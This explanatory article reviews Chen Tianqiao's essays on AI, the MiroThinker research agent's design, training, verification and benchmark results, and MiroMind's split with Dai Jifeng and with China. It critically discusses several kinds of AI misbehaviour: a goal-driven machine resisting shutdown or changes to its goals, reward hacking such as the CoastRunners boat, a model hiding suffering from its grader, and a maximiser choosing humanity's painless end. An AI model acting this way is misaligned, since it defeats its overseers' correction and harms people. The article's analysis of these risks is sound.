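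Chen argues that AI cannot be stopped because its developers face a prisoner's dilemma: each side gains by continuing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. This is a serious point, but he overstates it. Governments sometimes resolve such dilemmas with treaties and inspections, which is hard but not, as Chen puts it, a violation of "the laws of physics". Advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and both are physically easy to switch off. The dilemma also threatens his own plan to build human values into AI. If that work takes time or reduces performance, a developer who skips it gains an advantage, so the plan needs the same cooperation between rivals that he says is impossible.

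His warning about fighting also has some basis. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist people who might switch it off, since it could no longer reach that goal. But it has the same reason to resist people who want to change its goal. Entanglement would therefore have to happen before the machine could resist, when ordinary methods of control would still work. Choosing a machine's goals is also a very strong form of control, which Chen says he rejects.

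### Memory and pain as engineering

Chen proposes two ways to build human will into AI. Both rest on a theory of the self that he takes partly from John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who based personal identity on continuity of consciousness. Chen argues that the self is contained in memory and expressed through decisions. Memories shape decisions, which then become new memories, and this loop produces what he calls "functional awareness". He says this is not consciousness.

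Chen's first proposal is to make AI remember human history as its own past. He says that AI now reads about human suffering as somebody else's data, and that a bystander feels no compassion. He wants engineers to make it remember the winter in Auschwitz as something that happened to it, and the perpetrators' crimes as errors it once committed. To do this, he wants to "deceive" self-attention, the part of a language model that calculates how much each word in a text bears on the others.

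Self-attention has no special position for the self, so it is the wrong place to look. Language models already learn from vast numbers of first-person diaries, letters and memoirs. These teach a model how people write about pain but do not obviously make it care. Remembering cruelty does not reliably make people compassionate either, since some victims become cruel. Someone would also have to tell the machine which of its memories were crimes. Historians and governments disagree about many cases, and the labels would bring back the "labeled data" that Chen wanted to replace. Finally, a superintelligence would probably work out that it had never been in Auschwitz, and might then doubt everything else its makers had taught it.

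Chen's second proposal is about how the machine makes choices. Developers often train a model with a reward, a score that goes up when the model behaves as they want. Chen would subtract a huge amount from the score whenever a person suffers, and would add nothing for a sadist's pleasure. He calls the penalty "functional pain" and says a victim's suffering should have "absolute veto power".

Taken literally, the veto would stop almost everything, since surgery hurts and any new road will eventually injure someone. If the penalty for suffering were instead very large but not absolute, the score for a possible future would be *V* − *kS*, where *V* is everything good in it, *S* is the suffering and *k* is a very large number. Any future with people in it contains some suffering, so if *k* is large enough, it scores below the zero given to a future without people. A machine that maximised this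 score would choose a painless end to humanity, which is the result Chen wants to prevent. Philosophers have long made the same objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most. Chen could avoid it by also giving humanity's survival a very large positive value, but he would then have to say how much suffering he would accept for humanity to survive.

Another risk is reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing what its makers wanted. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where it earned points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. A model trained with Chen's penalty could similarly learn to avoid whatever its grader marks as suffering and hide the rest.

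A boat in a game is far simpler than a superintelligence, so the example shows only a possible danger. But a more capable system would probably be better at finding such gaps between the score and what it is meant to measure, and implanted memories would not remove them.

### Companies without managers

In late 2025, Chen applied similar ideas to business in an essay reprinted in Sun's *The Twilight of Management and the Dawn of Intelligence* (2025). He argues that management exists to make up for weaknesses of the human brain. Companies set numerical targets because people forget long-term goals, create layers of managers because a person can hold only about seven things in mind, and pay bonuses because motivation fades. He says AI agents remember everything, see the whole company at once and need no encouragement, so targets, hierarchies, bonuses, five-year plans and supervision all become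 obstacles. People would decide what the company is for, and agents would work out how to achieve it. But an agent's reward is itself a numerical target, and agents, like employees, can learn to raise their score without doing the job, which is a reason for more supervision. Chen also credits agents with the permanent memory and inner drive that he had said in October AI lacked. He concludes that such companies need a new "operating system", which suits Shanda well. The group's venture Evermind builds long-term memory for AI, and another, Tanka, sells an "AI-Native OS" based on this view of management, according to the Shanda announcement *From Discoverative AI to the Entropy of Tolerance* (PR Newswire, 2025).

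### Noah and the value of surprise

The same announcement contains "Genesis of Silicon: The Flood, Noah, and the Entropy of Tolerance", which Chen published nine days after the essay on entanglement. He reads the biblical Flood as a perfectly rational system clearing out human noise. God spares Noah because Noah can surprise the system, which cannot surprise itself. Chen concludes that people who want a place on the next ark must feel pain, ask illogical questions and endure when every calculation favors giving up. He borrows the word "entropy" from information theory, where an event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of surprise. By that measure a fair coin toss carries one bit, and pure noise carries more than any poem. Chen sees the difficulty and says that only "high-level semantic entropy" counts, but he never defines the term. The ending is also hard to reconcile with his earlier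 essay. Humanity survives as the Noah whom God is "willing to watch over", which is very close to the life of a pet. People who do repetitive work or merely vent their feelings drown, although in the earlier essay he wanted to give every victim a veto.

### Have his views changed?

Chen's later statements keep some of these ideas and drop others. In July 2026 he criticised schools for spending twenty years turning children into "humanoid APIs", according to Sina's *陈天桥谈AI时代教育* (2026). An API is the interface through which one program calls on another, and he meant that such people are predictable and easy to replace in bulk. He wants schools to raise people whom no machine can calculate. The Noah essay drew the same lesson, but with a threat of drowning that he leaves out here. Causality also remains a theme, at least in the title of the essay "Words Fall Silent, Causality Reveals Itself".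 MiroMind's *Realignment of Operational Focus and International Compliance Standards* refers readers to that essay for the company's vision.

Chen describes AI very differently in an undated essay, *I, MiroThinker, Do Not See an Inevitable AI Doom*, which he wrote in the voice of MiroMind's research agent. He was responding to "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo from the future in which AI destroys office jobs, laid-off workers stop spending, and struggling companies replace still more people with AI. Chen's narrator answers that this spiral might stop because falling prices can create new demand, some companies will use AI to make new products instead of cutting staff, and governments can change taxes and social insurance. The essay does not estimate whether these would be enough to stop it, and the narrator still expects a painful shock lasting two to five years.

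The narrator also says that it has no goals, fears or desires, and that AI only amplifies what people choose. The "God" in Chen's December 2025 essay had a goal of its own and would delete anyone who got in the way. Chen had also written that the race has "no brakes", but here he says that the future depends on human choices. He could explain the first difference by saying that one essay is about today's software and the other about a future superintelligence, but that would not explain the second. It may matter that the narrator is his company's product, which has to look safe to customers.

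TMTPost, the Chinese technology news site, published Chen's most recent speech on 6 November 2026. Its headline sums up his argument that competition in AI is moving from generating answers to verifying them, and that a model's ability lies in proving itself right, not in its size. In the speech, Chen also presented a new company, Apodex, which will work on self-improving AI and drug development. He still rejects size as the measure of a model, but the headline emphasizes proof, whereas he once emphasized resemblance to the brain. Proof is easier to test, at least in mathematics, where researchers can write an argument in a language such as Lean and have a computer check every step. Drug developers have no equivalent and must wait for laboratory experiments and years of trials on patients.

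## How has his AI company MiroMind fared?

Chen started MiroMind in 2025, before he published any of these essays. His partner was Dai Jifeng, an associate professor at Tsinghua University who had worked at the AI company SenseTime. In August they launched an open-source research assistant, Miro ODR. According to zhangxinyue, it scored 82.4 on GAIA, the test of multi-step questions on which the Chen Institute's system had ranked first the year before.

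MiroMind's next success was in forecasting. The FutureX benchmark tests how well AI agents predict events that have not happened yet, such as election results and movements in share prices, so they cannot look up the answers. MiroMind entered MiroFlow, a framework that organises a language model's work and supplies it with tools. MiroFlow rose from sixth place in August to first in September, according to MiroMind (2025), and was still first a week later, according to zhangxinyue (2025). MiroMind states on the code-sharing site GitHub that MiroFlow also supports models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the ranking is better evidence for the framework than for MiroMind's own models. Luck also matters in forecasting, and two weeks is a short time to judge by.

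Bloomberg reported that by April 2026 Chen had invested US$100 million in MiroMind, a twentieth of the US$2 billion that Shanda has committed to AI. It is unclear whether the US$2 billion includes the more than US$1 billion he promised for computing power in October 2025.

### How MiroThinker answers a question

MiroThinker, the company's main product, is a family of language models that MiroMind has trained to do research with a search engine and other tools. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025. Bai, Bing and colleagues explain in *MiroThinker* (2025) how it works:

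1. The model reads the question and writes a "thought", a passage about what it needs to find out next.
2. It chooses an action, such as a Google search, a request for information from a particular web page, or a piece of code to run on an isolated computer.
3. The tool returns a result. For web pages, a smaller language model first extracts the relevant parts.
4. The model adds the thought, the action and the result to its record and begins again.
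5. When it needs no more tools, it writes an answer based on the record.

A long search produces more text than a model can process at once. MiroThinker therefore keeps all its thoughts and actions but only the five most recent results. The team found that dropping the older results did not reduce its accuracy.

MiroMind started from Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained them further in three stages. The models first imitated solutions that MiroMind had generated with other companies' AI. They then learned from pairs of attempts, one right and one wrong. Finally, they practised with live tools. To make hard practice questions, the team combined facts from linked web pages and made the details vaguer, so that "Paris" became "a European capital" and no single search would find the answer.

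In the last stage the model makes several attempts at each question, and training reinforces those that do better than average. If *G* is the number of attempts and *R*ᵢ the reward for attempt *i*, the training signal for that attempt is

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (*R*₁ + … + *R*_G) / *G*.

The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, with a deduction for failing to follow the required format.

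The team describes three ways to improve such an agent. The first is model size, and version 1.0 came in sizes of 8, 30 and 72 billion parameters. The second is context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once, which was 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The third, which the team presents as its own contribution, is interaction depth, or how many times the model can use a tool and respond to the result. MiroThinker 1.0 could make up to 600 tool calls on one question, while earlier open models made fewer than 100.

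The evidence for interaction depth comes from the last stage of training, after which the 30-billion-parameter model searched for longer and its accuracy rose by 8 to 10 percentage points on average. But the same training may have taught the model to search better, so the comparison cannot show how much the longer searches contributed. The team admitted that some of the additional tool calls were redundant.

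Four months later the MiroMind team had largely revised this view. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) warns that longer searches can simply accumulate mistakes. On five benchmarks, the 30-billion-parameter model 1.7-mini did 16.7 percent better than a version 1.5 model of the same size, while using about 43 percent fewer rounds. The team also lowered the limit from 600 turns to 200 or 300. An agent that runs out of turns now discards everything and starts again from the question, up to five times.

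### Checking the answers

MiroMind presented MiroThinker-H1 in March 2026 alongside version 1.7. H1 adds checks during the search and at the end. Language models tend to follow the line of reasoning they rate most probable and then look for confirmation, so H1's "local verifier" prompts it to explore alternatives at each step and test them with its tools. The "global verifier" then assembles the evidence for the answer. If there is too little, the agent has to search further or try again. The system chooses the candidate answer with the most complete and reliable evidence.

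The method relies on answers often being easier to check than to find. It may take hours to identify a person who fits five obscure clues, but only minutes to confirm that a named person fits them.

The team tested the local verifier on 295 questions chosen because version 1.7 often got them wrong. Accuracy rose from 32.1 to 58.5 percent, and the average number of steps fell from 1,185 to 211. The gain in accuracy probably overstates the verifier's effect, because some of the older model's failures will have been bad luck that a second attempt would have corrected anyway. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the drop in steps.

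The checks also use a lot of computing power. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, H1 scored 85.9 with its default amount of computing power, 16 times the baseline. It needed 64 times the baseline to reach 88.2, the score MiroMind advertises.

### How it compares with rivals

In November 2025, MiroThinker 1.0 was among the best open research agents but trailed the leading commercial ones. Its largest version scored 47.1 on BrowseComp, compared with 54.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 68.9 for ChatGPT Agent. Version 1.5 followed in January 2026. VentureBeat reported that its 30-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 on the Chinese version of the test, ahead of the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2-Thinking. By March, MiroMind could claim first place on several benchmarks. The table gives H1's scores and those of the best competitor in the team's comparison.

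| Benchmark | What it tests | H1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 88.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 85.9 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | The same in Chinese | 84.4 | Seed 2.0 Pro, 82.4 |
| GAIA | Tasks that take several steps and tools | 88.5 | GPT-5, 76.4 |
| SEAL-0 | Questions with unreliable search results | 61.3 | Kimi K2.5, 57.4 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | Difficult science problems | 79.0 | GPT-5.2, 77.1 |
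| FinSearchComp | Financial search and analysis | 73.9 | GPT-5.2, 73.8 |
| MedBrowseComp | Medical search | 56.5 | Qwen3.5, 47.9 |
| xbench-DeepSearch-2510 | Long, difficult web searches | 72.0 | GPT-5, 75.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many academic fields | 47.7 | Seed 2.0 Pro, 54.2 |
| DeepSearchQA | Searches that require a complete answer | 80.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, 91.3 |
| SUPERChem | Reasoning in chemistry | 51.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 63.2 |

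These are good results for a company with about 60 scientists, but several of the wins are weaker than they look. H1 only ties with Gemini on BrowseComp when it runs on its default budget. Its large lead on GAIA is over GPT-5, which was seven months old by then, because the team had no GAIA scores for newer models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Most of the rival scores come from other companies' reports, so the systems may not have had the same tools or computing power.

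H1 does best at searching and worst where a model must also know a subject well. On Humanity's Last Exam, seven of the rival models beat it. The team also had AI systems write long reports on 50 topics. H1 scored 78.0 overall, behind ChatGPT's research mode (81.0) and well ahead of Manus (65.0), another agent with Chinese roots. Lidong Bing, one of H1's main developers, had helped design the grading method.

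MiroMind does not seem to have released a newer MiroThinker since. At the end of July 2026, its GitHub page still listed version 1.7 as the latest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since March, so H1's early 2026 lead on BrowseComp probably no longer holds.

### Does MiroThinker follow Chen's theory?

MiroThinker has part of one of the five brain-like capabilities that Chen considers necessary for discovery. H1's verifiers make the agent check whether it has enough evidence, which resembles the awareness of uncertainty that Chen calls metacognition. But Chen pairs metacognition with curiosity, and MiroThinker only investigates what a user asks.

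It lacks the other four, or at least nobody has shown that it has them. Its activity stops once it has answered, and it has no long-term memory, so it carries nothing from one question to the next. The team did not try to build a world model, and it did not train or test causal reasoning separately. The reward for a correct answer is the same whether the model understood the cause or just found the right web page.

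MiroThinker is much closer to what Chen calls the scaling path. The 2025 paper describes interaction depth as a third dimension of scaling, and H1 gets its best score by using four times as much computing power. MiroThinker's success does not support Chen's claim that the brain-like mechanisms must come first, though he has always said that the two paths work together, and a young company has good reason to sell what already works.

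The benchmarks do not test discovery either. Nearly all their questions have answers that somebody already knows. FutureX comes closest because its answers do not exist yet, but predicting an election is different from developing a new theory. Chen's November 2026 speech, which emphasized verification, describes what MiroMind had built by March better than his October 2025 speech does.

The project closest to his original theory is the Chen Institute's Spiking Intelligence Lab, which is separate from the company. MiroMind's list of releases, the latest from March 2026, includes no spiking model.

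### The break with Dai Jifeng

On 18 January 2026, MiroMind's *Strategic Realignment and Compliance Standards* (2026) announced that Dai was leaving immediately as "Technical Advisor", a role it said he had held since the company's early stages. He had evidently done much more than advise. At the launch in August 2025, zhangxinyue reported that the team worked under Dai's direction, and he was a co-author of the first MiroThinker paper. He may formally have been an adviser because he also had a post at Tsinghua.

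Dai told the Washington Post that he left MiroMind because it had tried to force him to move overseas. Chen denied this. Dai declined to comment on it to Bloomberg.

On 24 April reporters obtained an internal notice in which MiroMind accused Dai of making false statements and of a "business integrity breach". GMT8 Press' *Dispute over equity consideration?* (2026) reported the company's claim that Dai offered to resign on 15 January and volunteered 15 percent of the shares in a new company in return for the legal use of MiroMind's intellectual property. MiroMind said it also let him take the main members of its team in China. Dai had not responded publicly when GMT8 Press published its report.

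The notice weakens the company's description of Dai as an adviser, since advisers do not usually leave with the core team. It does not settle whether anyone pressed him to move. His account is plausible because the January statement made Singapore the only base for MiroMind's most advanced research, so a scientist in China who wanted to continue that work had reason to expect pressure to relocate. But if he was already planning his own company, he had another reason to leave. Both sides also had reason to care how the story looked to Chinese officials, who were by then investigating companies that moved technology abroad.

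Whatever the cause, MiroMind lost many people. The March paper thanks 19 former team members, including Dai, and lists 43 current contributors. It does not specify how many of the 19 left with him.

### The Manus case and the split from China

The investigation that caused the worry was into Manus, whose founders developed their AI agent in China. In the summer of 2025 they moved the headquarters and key staff to Singapore and cut dozens of jobs. In December the American company Meta bought Manus for about US$2 billion. Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

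On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the sale complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and overseas investment, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 28)* (2026). On 27 April the government ordered the companies to undo the deal, although Meta had completed it four months earlier and Manus was by then a Singaporean company. Officials evidently cared more about where the technology had come from than about where the company was registered.

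Like Manus, MiroMind had a Chinese founder, researchers in China and a base in Singapore, and it wanted foreign investors. But it was not selling itself to an American company, and Chen had lived abroad for 16 years. The January statement, ten days after the ministry's announcement, already separated the research in Singapore from regional subsidiaries that would sell AI applications.

Chen told Bloomberg that officials contacted his team in March and warned it not to transfer technology out of China on its own initiative. He said he resolved the matter by explaining his plan for internal "firewalls". MiroMind now prohibits its Chinese and overseas operations from sharing information or code with each other, and moves as few people, data and assets between them as it can. Chen compared this to "cutting off our own limbs" but called it a necessary compromise. He had hoped to bring Chinese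 and foreign scientists together, but now said companies "effectively have no choice but to pick a side".

Only Chen has described the outcome of these talks. The firewalls also deal mainly with future transfers, whereas the Manus investigation concerned technology that had already left. If Dai's team did important work on MiroThinker in China, the firewalls would not resolve questions about how that work reached Singapore.

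MiroMind then withdrew its product from China. It had opened its service to the public on phones and the web on 4 March (MiroMind, 2026), but was due to stop MiroThinker services in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau on 12 May. In an email to users, the company cited "business adjustments", offered refunds and a way to export their data, and gave no date for a return, according to OODA Loop's *Tech billionaire Chen Tianqiao’s MiroMind halts China services*. People in China who had already downloaded the open models could still run them.

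### New scientists and the search for investors

MiroMind replaced its scientific leadership with people based outside China. MiroMind (2026) announced three appointments on 12 March 2026. Simon Shaolei Du, of the University of Washington, took charge of training the reasoning models. Bo An, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, took over the software that runs the agents. Kaiyu Yang came from Meta to set up a laboratory for "verifiable AI", which will work on code and mathematical proofs whose correctness a machine can check.

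Yang's laboratory has the most left to demonstrate. MiroMind advertises a "provably right" system, but H1 only estimates how well the evidence supports its answers, and both the evidence and the estimate can be wrong. It is also hard to see how machine-checked proof would apply to finance, law and medicine, which MiroMind lists as markets.

The same announcement says the company is headquartered in Redwood City, California, although the January statement called it "Singapore-headquartered". The company's website now describes Singapore as a second centre for research and operations.

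In April, Chen expected MiroMind to raise money from outside investors for the first time in the second half of 2026. Bloomberg reported that the company was close to earning meaningful revenue from asset managers and energy infrastructure providers. As of early December, MiroMind does not seem to have announced a funding round, and Chen's US$100 million is still its only known investment.
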